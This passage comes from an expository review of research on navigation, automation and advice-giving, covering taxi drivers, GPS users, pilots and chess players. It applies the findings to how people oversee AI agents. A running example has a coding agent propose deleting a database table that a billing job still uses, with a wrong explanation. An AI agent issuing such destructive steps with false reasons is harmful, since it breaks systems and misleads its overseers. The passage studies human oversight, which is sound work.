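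Following the same people over time gives better evidence of cause. For *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned 79 men at the start of taxi training and 31 similar men who were not training. Three to four years later, they rescanned 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had not, and all 31 non-trainees. At the start, the three groups did not differ measurably in brain structure, memory or intelligence. By the end, those who qualified had gained grey matter (the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies) in the rear of the hippocampus. The researchers found no change in the other two groups.

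The study did not randomly assign trainees to pass or fail, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Those who qualified had trained for about 35 hours a week, compared with 17 for the others, and Woollett and Maguire acknowledge that the successful trainees may have had a genetic advantage in how readily their brains change. Still, the growth came after training began, so it cannot simply be a difference that existed beforehand.

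The men who did not qualify, like those who did, were better than the untrained men at judging which London landmarks were close to each other, although their hippocampi had not measurably grown. People can therefore learn a good deal about a city without any change that a scanner detects, so asking them what they know is a better way to measure their knowledge than a scan.

Expertise also seems to weaken some kinds of memory. The newly qualified drivers were worse than the untrained men at redrawing a complicated figure after 30 minutes. An earlier comparison, *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, found that licensed drivers also remembered fewer pairs of words. Maguire suspected that the rear of the hippocampus grows at the expense of the front. The trainees' scans did not show the front shrinking, though it might shrink later.

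Expertise may also make it harder to learn new parts of a familiar place. Woollett and Maguire (2010), in *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, found that taxi drivers learned the layout of an unfamiliar town better than other people did. But when the drivers had to fit a new district into their mental map of London, they did worse than they had with the separate town. An engineer with years of experience of one system might have similar trouble when part of it is redesigned.

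Retired taxi drivers show the opposite pattern from working ones in both the hippocampus and memory tests. Woollett and Maguire take this as a hint that the changes may reverse when drivers stop using what they know. That would fit Bainbridge's argument that operators keep their knowledge only through frequent use. But the retired drivers were different people from the working ones, so the comparison doesn't show that any individual's brain changed back.

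### People who use GPS for years

The taxi studies concern people who learned an unusual amount. Dahmani and Bohbot instead studied what happens to ordinary drivers who rely on GPS. They tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and used detailed interviews to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use.

The tests took place in two virtual mazes, without GPS. In one, participants stood at the centre of 12 paths and saw two neighbouring paths at a time, one of which led to a hidden object. Suppose the left-hand path leads to the object and lies just to the right of some pyramids. A participant can learn where the path is relative to the pyramids, or simply learn to go left on seeing them. Both strategies work until the researchers pair the same path with its neighbour on the other side, which puts it on the right. A participant who learned the path's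 position still finds the object, but one who learned to go left takes the wrong path.

In the other maze, participants drew a map from memory and described the landmarks they had used. About three years later, 13 of the 50 retook the tests. The table gives the correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A negative number means people who used GPS more did worse (middle column) or declined more (right-hand column).

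| Measure | Lifetime hours of GPS use (50 people) | Hours since the first test, and change in score (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-paired paths, first try | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.05 (−0.60 to 0.60) |
| Re-paired paths, second try | −0.08 (−0.36 to 0.15) | −0.68 (−0.91 to −0.10) |
| Map drawing | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.52 (−0.79 to −0.21) |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 (−0.38 to −0.05) | −0.32 (−0.68 to −0.05) |
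| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 (−0.42 to −0.09) | −0.57 (−0.95 to 0.61) |

These links are weak in the full group, where lifetime GPS use accounts for at most about 7% of the variation in any of these scores. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 33 correlations for the full group, including those for two other measures of GPS habits, and nine were statistically significant. Chance alone would usually produce one or two, but the measures overlap, so the nine are not separate pieces of evidence.

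The links in the follow-up are stronger but are based on 13 people. The results for map drawing and landmarks used agree with those of the full group, but the results for the re-paired paths differ. Heavier users did worse on the first try in one analysis and declined on the second try in the other.

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use probably caused the decline. They reason that if people had turned to GPS to compensate for poor spatial memory, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction lower, but heavy users did not (r = 0.07).

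This argument depends on people knowing how good their sense of direction is. In the maze where participants drew maps, these self-ratings had no significant relationship with any score. Heavy GPS users could therefore have been poor at forming maps all along without realising it. The same check in the follow-up is even less informative. The correlation between GPS use and change in self-rated sense of direction was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which is compatible with almost any relationship. A new job or some other change could also have affected both how people drove and how well they scored.

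The causal interpretation is plausible, and the learning experiments make it more plausible, but this study supports it only modestly. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small follow-up.

Other researchers have found less evidence of harm. In *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) gave 108 Chinese students a translated version of Dahmani and Bohbot's questionnaire on GPS dependence. The students then studied a building on a three-dimensional street map and had to find it on a rotated view from above. Those who felt more dependent on GPS were neither slower nor less accurate. They looked at slightly more points on the map (r = 0.20), but this correlation was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Yan and colleagues also cite a survey of 550 navigation app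 users that found no significant link between how often people used the apps and the spatial strategies they reported. Neither result rules out harm, since reading a map on a screen for 15 seconds is quite different from learning a place by moving through it.

### Does GPS use shrink the hippocampus?

Some writers on AI go further and say that GPS shrinks the brain. For example, *The GPS for Thinking* (2026), an essay warning that students who rely on AI may lose the ability to monitor their own thinking, says neuroimaging has confirmed that frequent GPS users have less grey matter in the hippocampus. It cites Dahmani and Bohbot's paper by the correct title but gives the year as 2017 instead of 2020.

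Dahmani and Bohbot used maze tests and questionnaires, not brain scans, and called for future research on whether long-term GPS use affects the hippocampus. They suggested that it might, because earlier studies had found more grey matter there in people who navigate by the relations between landmarks. But finding that GPS use is linked to strategy, and that strategy is linked to brain volume in different people, doesn't show that GPS use reduces brain volume.

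It is also doubtful that a slightly smaller hippocampus would mean worse navigation. Clark, Maguire and colleagues scanned 217 healthy adults aged 20 to 41, excluding taxi drivers, pilots and others with unusual navigation experience. The participants watched films of two overlapping routes through an Irish town four times, then had to recognise scenes, judge distances between landmarks, put photographs in order and draw maps. Their scores varied widely, but the researchers found almost no sign that people with a larger hippocampus did better.

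The researchers analysed the front and rear of the hippocampus separately, compared the best and worst performers, and examined men and women separately. Only one navigation result was statistically significant, a link between grey matter and performance at putting the photographs in order, and it came from the edge of a cluster centred outside the hippocampus.

In 2019, Steven Weisberg and colleagues had also found no link among 90 people who navigated a virtual environment. Another group reanalysed their data and reported a link that depended on how well people navigated or thought they did. Clark and colleagues are sceptical because the link appeared for only one of five measures and the reanalysis did not correct for the number of tests.

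Several earlier studies found a link between hippocampal size and navigation ability, but most had only 20 to 30 participants. With 25 people, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is at least about 0.5. Clark and colleagues tested 217 people, which gives the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19. They could therefore have missed a very weak relationship, but probably not one strong enough for hippocampal size to be useful in predicting how well a healthy adult navigates. They suggest that measurable changes in volume may appear only after extreme training like that of taxi drivers.

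Older people may be different, because disease can destroy tissue in and around the hippocampus. *SPACE* (2026) presents a digital tool for assessing the hippocampus in older adults. But using such tools to look for signs of disease is not evidence that satnavs cause it.

### From streets to AI oversight

Javadi and colleagues' study is the most useful of these for thinking about AI oversight because its participants already knew the area. The scans suggest that people can know a place's layout without calling it to mind while someone else makes the decisions.

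The same could happen to the engineer in the database case. In her dependency diagram, the degree of the customer table is the number of programs connected to it. Planning the migration herself would make her think about those connections before removing the table, but if she approves the agent's steps one at a time, she may never think of the billing job, even though she repaired it last spring. Her catch rate with a world model would then be little better than without one, and the hours she spent keeping up with the system would be partly wasted. It might help to ask her which programs use the table before showing her step 4, for the same reason that cognitive forcing might help.

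However, Javadi and colleagues told their participants not to navigate, whereas an overseer's task is to judge the instruction. An engineer who takes the review seriously may recall what she knows without prompting.

The taxi studies give a rough sense of how long it takes to build an expert's world model. If the successful trainees kept up their average hours throughout, they spent roughly 5,800 hours learning London. Few companies would pay for that much training, and few overseers need to know a system as thoroughly as a taxi driver knows London. But someone who only looks over a diagram now and then will not acquire an expert's knowledge.

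It is unknown whether learning a software system depends on the hippocampus in the same way. It may in part, since the hippocampus also supports memory for relations between things other than places. Javadi and colleagues also expect the prefrontal areas they identified to be active in other tasks that require searching through options. *The GPS for Thinking* acknowledges that its analogy is untested and may conflate navigation, which depends on the hippocampus, with monitoring one's own thinking, which depends on prefrontal areas. In his response to Javadi and colleagues' study, the neurobiologist Christopher Connolly noted that brain training improves people at the trained task but not necessarily at others. By the same reasoning, a driver whose sense of direction declines from using a satnav does not necessarily get worse at checking code.

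None of these researchers measured whether people notice a wrong instruction. Javadi and colleagues came closest. In some of their films, participants were told to press the button for one street, did so, and then saw the film go down another. The prefrontal response to alternative routes did not appear, but the researchers did not report whether anyone noticed that the film had not followed the instruction.

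## Does knowing the territory help people catch wrong instructions?

Other researchers have deliberately given people wrong instructions and recorded who followed them. The case for overviews depends on people with better knowledge catching more of these errors. The most direct test would teach one group about a place or system but not another, then give both groups the same wrong instruction. Experiments on driving, process control and flight planning have only come close to this.

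### Wrong directions on the road

In 2013, Kennedy and Bliss put drivers in a simulator with a navigation aid that gave five correct directions and then told them to turn left where signs clearly prohibited it. Of the drivers, 79.5% made the turn, and 72.7% of those said they did so because the aid had told them to. *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance* (Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes) reports these figures and describes a follow-up.

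To avoid the illegal turn, drivers only had to read the sign and believe it over the aid; they did not need to know the city. The follow-up therefore gave people some knowledge of the route first. Before driving a simulated ambulance, 41 students spent 12 minutes studying the best route on a map and in pictures of its turns and stops. They then drove twice with an aid whose fourth direction led away from that route.

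On the first drive, 15 of the 41 participants ran out of time, compared with 6 on the second. The researchers had described the aid as either 75% or 95% reliable, but the description made no significant difference. Kennedy and colleagues think participants recognised the bad directions on the first drive but hesitated to abandon the aid, then quickly ignored it on the second and drove the route they had learned.

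The experiment can't establish whether their knowledge of the route helped participants catch the wrong instruction, because everyone had studied the route and there was no untrained group for comparison. By the second drive, participants had also driven through the city once already, which could by itself explain the improvement. The paper reports times, distances and completed stops, but not how many people obeyed the wrong fourth direction.

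*Feedback and Direction Sources Influence Navigation Decision Making on Experienced Routes* (2019) gives a better idea of how often people abandon what they already know. In three experiments, 157 students learned simulated routes by travelling each one three times. They then repeated each route while a GPS, a recorded stranger or a recorded friend gave directions, some of them wrong. In the stranger and friend experiments, students got no directions at half of the junctions, which showed how well they remembered the turns on their own. The table shows how often students chose the right turn when they never found out whether their choices were correct.

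| Source of directions | Correct directions | No directions | Wrong directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 87% | Not tested | 52% |
| Stranger | 72% | 83% | 64% |
| Friend | 88% | 82% | 73% |

So people who knew most of the turns still followed wrong directions. If the GPS group knew the routes as well as the other two groups did, the wrong directions made them miss more than a third of the turns they would otherwise have got right. They also took longer to choose when the GPS was wrong (0.91 seconds, compared with 0.76), which suggests they sometimes noticed the conflict. Many participants said they had little confidence in their spatial knowledge, although the researchers did not measure confidence systematically.

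Other participants saw the correct turn after every choice, so they could discover that the GPS was wrong half the time. They chose correctly at about 70% of junctions whether the GPS was right or wrong. Their average accuracy was no better than that of people without feedback, but their catch rate was higher, at 69% compared with 52%. The engineer in the database case, by contrast, finds out that approving the deletion was a mistake only when the invoices fail.

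These students had learned sequences of turns on roads without distinctive landmarks. The experiments did not test whether survey knowledge protects people better, but it might, since someone who knows that the station lies to the east has another reason to doubt a turn to the west.

Knowing a place can even make people worse at using good information. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998), Kantowitz and two colleagues recruited 48 people who had driven in Seattle for almost five years on average. The drivers made simulated trips through Seattle and through an invented city with the same road network. Each trip began with a $15 bonus, which shrank whenever a driver chose a slow road or got into heavy traffic.

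Even when every traffic report was accurate, drivers lost more money per trip in Seattle ($10.34) than in the invented city ($8.67). They asked for about as many reports in both places but were more confident in Seattle, where the researchers suggest they gave more weight to their own expectations about traffic. Inaccurate reports did not cost them less in Seattle.

A supervisor's knowledge of a system may not include recent changes. For example, an engineer who remembers that the billing job reads the old customer table may wrongly block the table's deletion if a colleague switched the job to a different table last week.

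Drivers sometimes correct their GPS on real roads. Barry Brown and Eric Laurier filmed ordinary journeys for *The Normal Natural Troubles of Driving with GPS* (2012). They argue that drivers and passengers actively interpret the instructions in light of the road and their own plans. But films like these can't show what share of wrong instructions people catch, because the errors that nobody in the car notices are the hardest to find.

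A driver can also ignore an instruction without catching an error, for example by ignoring "turn around" because she is stopping for groceries. Hipp, Schaub and colleagues (2010), in *Interaction Weaknesses of Personal Navigation Devices*, tested five devices on a trip between Ulm and Munich and classified over 40% of their messages as false. They counted a message as false if it conflicted with where the driver wanted to go, and they had deliberately left the planned route several times.

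### Displays that reveal faults

Ecological displays, which show how the parts of a system constrain one another, have had longer trials. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month experiment by Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente on DURESS II, a simulated plant that heats and stores water. One group used an ecological display and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started the plant, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults.

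People with the ecological display generally detected faults sooner and diagnosed them more accurately, but results varied widely between individuals. In a companion paper from 1998, the same researchers concluded that the display led to deep knowledge of the plant only in people who actively thought about what it showed them. Others learned to respond to its visual patterns without understanding much of what the patterns represented. This fits Bainbridge's suspicion that people learn little from a display they can absorb without thinking. The trial had only a handful of participants, so it is hard to separate differences between people from differences between displays.

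The ecological display stayed on the screen while people looked for faults. The trial is therefore better evidence for having an overview available when something goes wrong than for the value of knowledge that people have to remember. The faults were also failures of the plant itself, and nobody had to reject bad advice.

In the master's thesis *Ecological Interface Design: Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making*, Bijsterbosch (2015) added bad advice to a simulated air traffic control task. Sixteen students and researchers directed aircraft using an ecological display, which showed the combinations of speed and heading that would bring a selected aircraft too close to another. Eight of them could also point at a second aircraft to see which combinations it ruled out.

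In some scenarios, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 nautical miles from its true one. The radar map showed the true position, but the ecological display and the computer's recommendations used the false one. Three of the four recommendations in each of these scenarios would have sent an aircraft into a new conflict. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation before it took effect automatically.

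People who could see which aircraft caused which restriction identified the faulty aircraft significantly more often. The other group's comments suggest that they could also tell something was wrong but were less able to say which aircraft was responsible. Yet the first group did not reject significantly more of the bad recommendations, and both groups often accepted them.

Finding the fault and rejecting the advice were evidently separate steps. Some participants ran out of time to find a safe alternative. Others rejected good recommendations because they preferred their own solution, so a rejection did not reliably show that someone had spotted an error. With eight people per group, the experiment could also have missed a real improvement in rejections.

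### When a computer suggests the route

Pilots know a great deal about weather and aircraft, so an experiment with pilots can show what a computer's suggestion does to people who already have the relevant knowledge. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly gave each one of three versions of a planning tool:

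- With the sketching version, pilots built a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time.
- With the request version, they could also ask the computer for the shortest route that kept turbulence and rain below limits they chose.
- With the automatic version, they had both of these tools, but the computer showed them its own suggested route at the start.

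All three versions gave access to the same weather maps. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. The results below come from the pilots.

In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. Of the 20 who could get suggestions, 18 took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther north. Four sketchers also worked out a route to the south in detail, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

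Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single navigation point. Sketchers had to zoom in to draw the next leg from there, and they saw that the direct line ran close to the forecast storm. This prompted them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country, where it appeared clear of the weather. The researchers also failed to foresee, when they designed the case, that uncertainty about the storm would matter.

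The computer's route in that case was reasonable, but its route in the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was poor. The program treated the forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge, although a western route was safer.

| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out more than one general direction in detail |
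|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With ten pilots per version, a gap as large as the one between sketching and automatic suggestions would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The pilots' reasoning is more informative. Almost all of those who saw the suggestion first worked out an alternative. But several rejected a western route solely because of moderate turbulence near its end, then went back to the suggested eastern route without asking how its storms might develop. Although they compared more routes, the suggestion had narrowed what they examined, because they looked for faults in the alternative and accepted the computer's plan by default.

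One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen. The sketcher who went east said the same. He had planned one leg at a time and never compared the two whole routes. Both men could recognise the better plan afterwards, so lack of knowledge does not explain their choices. The researchers also found no apparent relationship between a pilot's flying experience and performance in the study.

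Planning without suggestions also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers flew south of a storm into headwinds, which took about 3% more fuel and 8 more minutes than the northern route would have. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the wind map. In the third case, one sketcher went so far around the weather that he used 24% more fuel than the western route required. People who favour directives could reasonably point out that the computer's suggestions were good in three of the four cases.

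### When automation chooses the action

The flight-planning results fit a broader pattern. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and compared them using the four stages of automation described earlier. When the automation worked, people performed better and had less to do as machines took over more of the work. When it failed, those who had relied on more automation tended to do worse and were less aware of the situation.

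The damage was most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. This is roughly the difference between directives and overviews, so the finding is some of the best evidence that the form of assistance matters. It suggests that the engineer would cope better with a failure if she had been using an automatically drawn dependency diagram than if an agent had been telling her what to delete.

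However, "failure" in such experiments can mean that the automation stops and the person has to take over. That tests whether people can do the job themselves, and someone who can might still approve a wrong instruction from a system that seems to be working. The pattern also doesn't show that knowledge protects people. Those who choose their own actions may know more, but they may also be paying more attention when the failure happens.

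Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings predict how people perform in complex workplaces. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from experiments. A software company with thousands of interacting programs is probably closer to the systems they have in mind than to a typical laboratory task.

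### Not knowing, not looking and not daring to overrule

An overseer can miss an error for three different reasons, and better knowledge directly addresses only one of them. The engineer may not know that the billing job reads the old customer table. She may know it but approve step 4 without thinking of the billing job. Or she may think of the job and decide that the agent must have dealt with it already. For errors that only such knowledge can expose, her catch rate is roughly

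catch rate = k × l × o

- k is the share of errors for which she knows the fact that exposes them.
- l is the share of those errors for which she compares that fact with the instruction.
- o is the share of the resulting conflicts in which she overrules the AI and makes the right decision.

Suppose k is 80%, l is 50% and o is 75%, so she catches 30% of the errors. Teaching her everything about the system would raise k to 100% but her catch rate only to 37.5%. If she instead learned nothing new but checked 80% of the relevant instructions against what she already knows, she would catch 48%. These numbers are invented. The three shares are also not independent in practice, since people who know a system well may find conflicts more easily and trust their own judgement more. They may also trust their judgement too much, as the Seattle drivers seem to have done.

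| Cause of the missed error | Closest evidence | What might help the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | More accurate diagnosis of faults with ecological displays | A dependency diagram from a reliable source |
| Not looking | Pilots who never considered that the forecast might be wrong | Planning the step herself before she sees the agent's version |
| Not daring to overrule | Students who gave up turns they had learned | A record of the agent's past errors, and an easy way to pause it |

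Real cases can be hard to attribute to one cause. Drivers who made the illegal left turn may have overlooked the sign, or seen it and assumed the aid was right. The title of Kennedy and Bliss's 2013 paper, *Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Driving Task*, suggests the first explanation, but the drivers said they turned because they were following the aid's instruction, which fits both.

The evidence is strongest that people find faults better when they have a good overview in front of them, and that receiving a finished plan changes what they examine. The evidence is much weaker that remembered knowledge leads people to refuse wrong instructions, and the case for overviews depends most on this claim. The students and pilots often had the knowledge they needed and still followed bad advice.

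## Does high-level advice from AI leave people with better judgement?

Experienced pilots examined less when they were given a finished plan, even though they knew enough to question it. An AI could instead settle only part of a decision, by suggesting a general strategy, warning that a choice matters, or offering a short list of options. The hope is that people who have to work out the rest will keep thinking, and will judge better when the advice stops or is wrong.

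High-level advice differs from an overview. A traveller told to "head for the river" has a more general instruction than one told to "turn left", but still doesn't learn how the river relates to the rest of the town. Most of the experiments below compare vaguer directives with more exact ones, and only the study of airline pilots tests something close to an overview.

### The whole pattern or some of its parts

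Szőcs, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *The Forest for the Trees*, gave people a row of eight squares, each of which could be one of two colours, making 256 possible combinations. Each of the four pairs of squares sat inside a rectangle whose colour showed whether the two squares matched. Every combination earned points, and participants had 20 tries per round to find high-scoring ones.

The points from each pair depended on three hidden weights, which changed every round:

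points = h × (1 if the squares match, −1 if not) + l₁x₁ + l₂x₂

Here x is 1 for a square of one colour and −1 for the other, say orange and lavender. Suppose h is 2, l₁ is 1 and l₂ is −3.

| First square | Second square | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | Orange | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 |
| Orange | Lavender | −2 + 1 + 3 = 2 |
| Lavender | Orange | −2 − 1 − 3 = −6 |
| Lavender | Lavender | 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 |

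Some participants got global advice, which recommended a colour for each of the four rectangles and in effect showed whether each pair of squares should match. Others got local advice, which gave the exact colours of the squares in only two of the pairs. Both kinds contained four bits of information, meaning they cut the 256 possible combinations to 16. Global advice left two options in each of four pairs (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), and local advice left four options in each of two pairs (4 × 4). The researchers chose the weights so that both kinds of advice were worth about the same.

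The 97 participants played three rounds alone, six with advice and three more alone. Both groups scored higher with advice, and the group given global advice gained more. Scores fell when the advice stopped, and the drop did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.085). The experiment therefore doesn't show that global advice left people better at the task.

The global group benefited more from the advice when they followed it, though they did not follow it more often. Their choices also often agreed with local advice they had never seen. Szőcs and colleagues take this as a sign that people combined global advice with their own reasoning.

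Global advice may also have left an easier problem, even though both kinds of advice left 16 combinations to search. Each pair earns its points independently. If the advice stayed fixed and the points had no random error, someone with global advice could find the best combination in five tries, one for a starting combination and one for switching each of the four pairs. Someone with local advice would need seven, because each of the two open pairs has three alternatives to test. The real game was messier because suggestions changed from try to try.

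The rectangles also made the high-level pattern visible on the screen. Szőcs and colleagues warn that in real tasks, people might not realise that a suggestion is about the high-level structure.

### The best move or a warning that the move matters

An AI can tell people only that a decision deserves care and leave the choice to them. In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this kind of advice with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. The players ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held master titles.

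In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it marked the same moments as important without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). Players also played some games with no help.

Action signals, which told players the best move, improved the immediate move most. But when players moved without help afterwards, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals improved the immediate move less but led to stronger play on later moves. Players did better with either kind of signal than with none, so the benefit of action signals outweighed the later mistakes.

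One explanation is that players stopped thinking. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes a participant who "got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating".

Another possibility is that the best move took players into positions they did not understand. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out that recommending the optimal action assumes the person will also act optimally afterwards, which they may not manage. For example, a bold move might win 70% of games for a chess program but only 40% for a player who can't see the follow-up, while a quieter move wins 60% for the program and 55% for the player. The quieter move is then better advice for that player, even though the program would do better with the bold one. Narayanan and colleagues propose choosing advice based on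 what the person is likely to do next.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If players stopped thinking, an AI should reveal fewer answers. If they got lost, it could keep giving answers but pick ones that people can build on. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by comparing players who chose the move that led to a position with players who were told to make it.

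In the database case, if the agent carries out three steps of a migration differently than the engineer would have and then hands her the fourth, she may be out of practice, unfamiliar with the current state of the system, or both.

Attention signals seem useful for oversight because they prompt people to think without telling them what to conclude, but they depend on the AI's ability to identify critical moments. The chess program could do this, whereas a coding agent that has overlooked the billing job would have no particular basis for flagging step 4. It could still follow a blanket rule, such as flagging every deletion.

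### An exact number or a rule to apply

Blaettchen and Sinchaisri, in *Precise or Broad?*, give the most detailed account of what people keep after advice ends. They begin with a simple model. While advice is available, the chance that someone chooses the best action is

α + βe₁

where e₁ is the effort the person makes, α is the chance of getting it right with no effort, and β is how much effort helps. Precise advice, such as "charge 60%", has a higher α because anyone can carry it out. Broad advice, such as "charge enough for this segment and the next", has a higher β because people who think it through learn how the task works. When the person later faces a new task alone, the chance becomes

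e₂ × [λ + (1 − δ)²α + (1 − δ)βe₁]

- e₂ is the effort made on the new task.
- λ is how much that effort helps someone who learned nothing from the advice.
- δ is how different the new task is, from 0 (the same) to 1 (unrelated).

If δ is 0.5, a quarter of α carries over, compared with half of βe₁. So the model predicts that broad advice is more useful later if the new task is moderately different. If the task is nearly the same, people can reuse the answers that precise advice gave them, and if it is unrelated, neither kind of advice helps. The experiments matter because these predictions assume that understanding survives a change of task better than remembered answers do.

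Participants drove a simulated electric car along a motorway and tried to arrive as early as possible. Each stop to charge cost 30 minutes plus charging time, and charging slowed down as the battery filled. Running out of charge cost 300 minutes. To do well, people had to learn when to charge for two segments at once. Using the game's formula for charging time, a driver with an empty battery who needs the same charge for each of the next two segments would spend the following time at stops:

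| Charge needed per segment | One stop for both segments | A stop for each segment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91 minutes | 102 minutes |
| 30% | 144 minutes | 138 minutes |

Combining the stops is better for short segments and splitting them is better for longer ones. Random traffic delays made the choice harder.

The first experiment had 90 participants. The maximum score was 1, for the best possible journey time. In the last round with advice, when traffic was hard to predict, people with precise advice averaged 0.95 and people with broad advice averaged 0.65. Without advice, the precise group still did better on the same map. On a longer map, the broad group scored slightly higher (0.70 to 0.62), but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

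The second experiment had 400 participants and tested a third kind of advice, which added "assuming worst-case traffic" to the broad rule. After the advice ended, half the participants stayed on the familiar map, where the expected traffic changed in the final round. The others moved to a longer map. The middle row below covers people whose advice came without an explanation.

| Average score | Precise | Broad, with worst case | Broad |
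|---|---|---|---|
| Last round with advice | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Final round alone, familiar map with new traffic | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Rounds alone on a longer map | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The middle row is the best evidence in these experiments that broad advice leaves people with better judgement. The difference between broad and precise advice was statistically significant (p = 0.015), and the equal scores on the longer map fit the prediction that a big enough change removes the benefit. But the result is fragile. The version that mentioned worst-case traffic was also a general rule that people had to apply themselves. If people learn by working out the number, that version should have helped too, but its users did not do significantly better than the precise group.

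A short explanation removed most of the difference. Some participants saw a reason with each piece of advice, for example that charging for two segments at once saves a 30-minute stop. On the familiar map, explanations raised the precise group's average score after the advice ended from 0.75 to 0.87, while the broad group's fell from 0.89 to 0.85. This suggests that directives can still teach people the logic behind them if the AI explains it. However, the explanations were all correct. An incorrect one, such as the coding agent's reason for deleting the customer table, would teach the engineer something false.

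### Absorbing the logic or just complying

When a driver is told to charge 60% and does so, her choice alone can't reveal whether she understood the advice. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri tackle this with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from people's choices to the goals that would explain them. They assume that someone with advice follows it with probability c and otherwise uses her own strategy:

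P(choice) = c × P(choice if she follows the advice) + (1 − c) × P(choice under her own strategy)

The method represents each person's own strategy as a weighted mixture of seven considerations, drawn from what participants in a pilot study said about their decisions. These include journey time, simplicity, the risk of running out of charge, and a preference for charging for one segment or two. The method finds the weights that best explain people's choices. After the advice ends, c is zero, so every choice reflects the person's own strategy. A driver who still combines short segments and splits long ones has probably learned the logic behind the advice, while one who goes back to filling the battery whenever she stops was probably just complying.

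Blaettchen and Sinchaisri analysed 3,666 journeys by 549 people, some of whom received precise advice and others broad advice. Those with precise advice followed it more often, but once it ended, they went back to simple strategies and to worrying about running out of charge. After broad advice ended, people kept more of their focus on when to combine or split charges.

It is hard to tell understanding from a memorised rule with this method. The broad advice was often to charge for this segment and the next, so someone who had only memorised that sentence would also seem to value charging for two segments. In addition, many sets of goals can explain the same choices. The test scores are easier to interpret, because people relying on a memorised rule should score badly where it no longer applies.

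In the first experiment, 76% of the people who made near-optimal choices with broad advice still made them without it, compared with 55% for precise advice. This comparison is biased toward broad advice, because almost anyone can follow an exact number, but the people who did well with a vague rule were probably better at the task to begin with.

### Good advice that looked wrong

People can also reject correct high-level advice. *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, by Lee and Sinchaisri, describes an earlier experiment in which 1,011 people managed a virtual kitchen, assigning chopping, cooking and plating to three workers. Partway through, the chef left, and participants had to fill the same orders with only a sous-chef and a server.

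An algorithm analysed previous games and produced the tip "Server should cook twice". Participants knew that the server took 12 units of time to cook a burger, compared with 8 for the sous-chef. But the sous-chef could do something else while the server cooked. Of those who got the tip, 19% reached the best possible result in the final round, compared with fewer than 1% of everyone else. But in any one round, 24% to 48% of them followed it. Previous players had suggested a different tip, to have the server cook once. It was worse, but 83% to 88% of those who got it followed it.

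This complicates the idea that overseers catch errors by noticing a mismatch with what they know. The participants noticed a mismatch, and the fact they relied on was true, but other facts also mattered. Someone who knew how the jobs fitted together could have seen why the slower cook should take two burgers.

Lee and Sinchaisri also read what 247 recipients of the tip wrote about it. Some treated it as a rule, others as a general hint or as something to try once. Several ignored it at first and returned to it when their own plans failed. One dropped it after a single bad round, though the round may have gone badly because they applied the tip poorly. With high-level advice, it can be hard to tell whether a bad result came from wrong advice or from good advice applied poorly.

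### A recommendation with a gap in it

Zhang and colleagues built a flaw into the advice. When Hamburg airport closed in the scenario described earlier, the AI's top recommendation was Hanover, despite the traffic there. Each of the 32 pilots used one of four versions of the system, only two of which gave recommendations.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover at least partly because of traffic |
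|---|---|---|
| Plain table of airports | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations in the emergency | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Coloured hints throughout the flight | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints throughout, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

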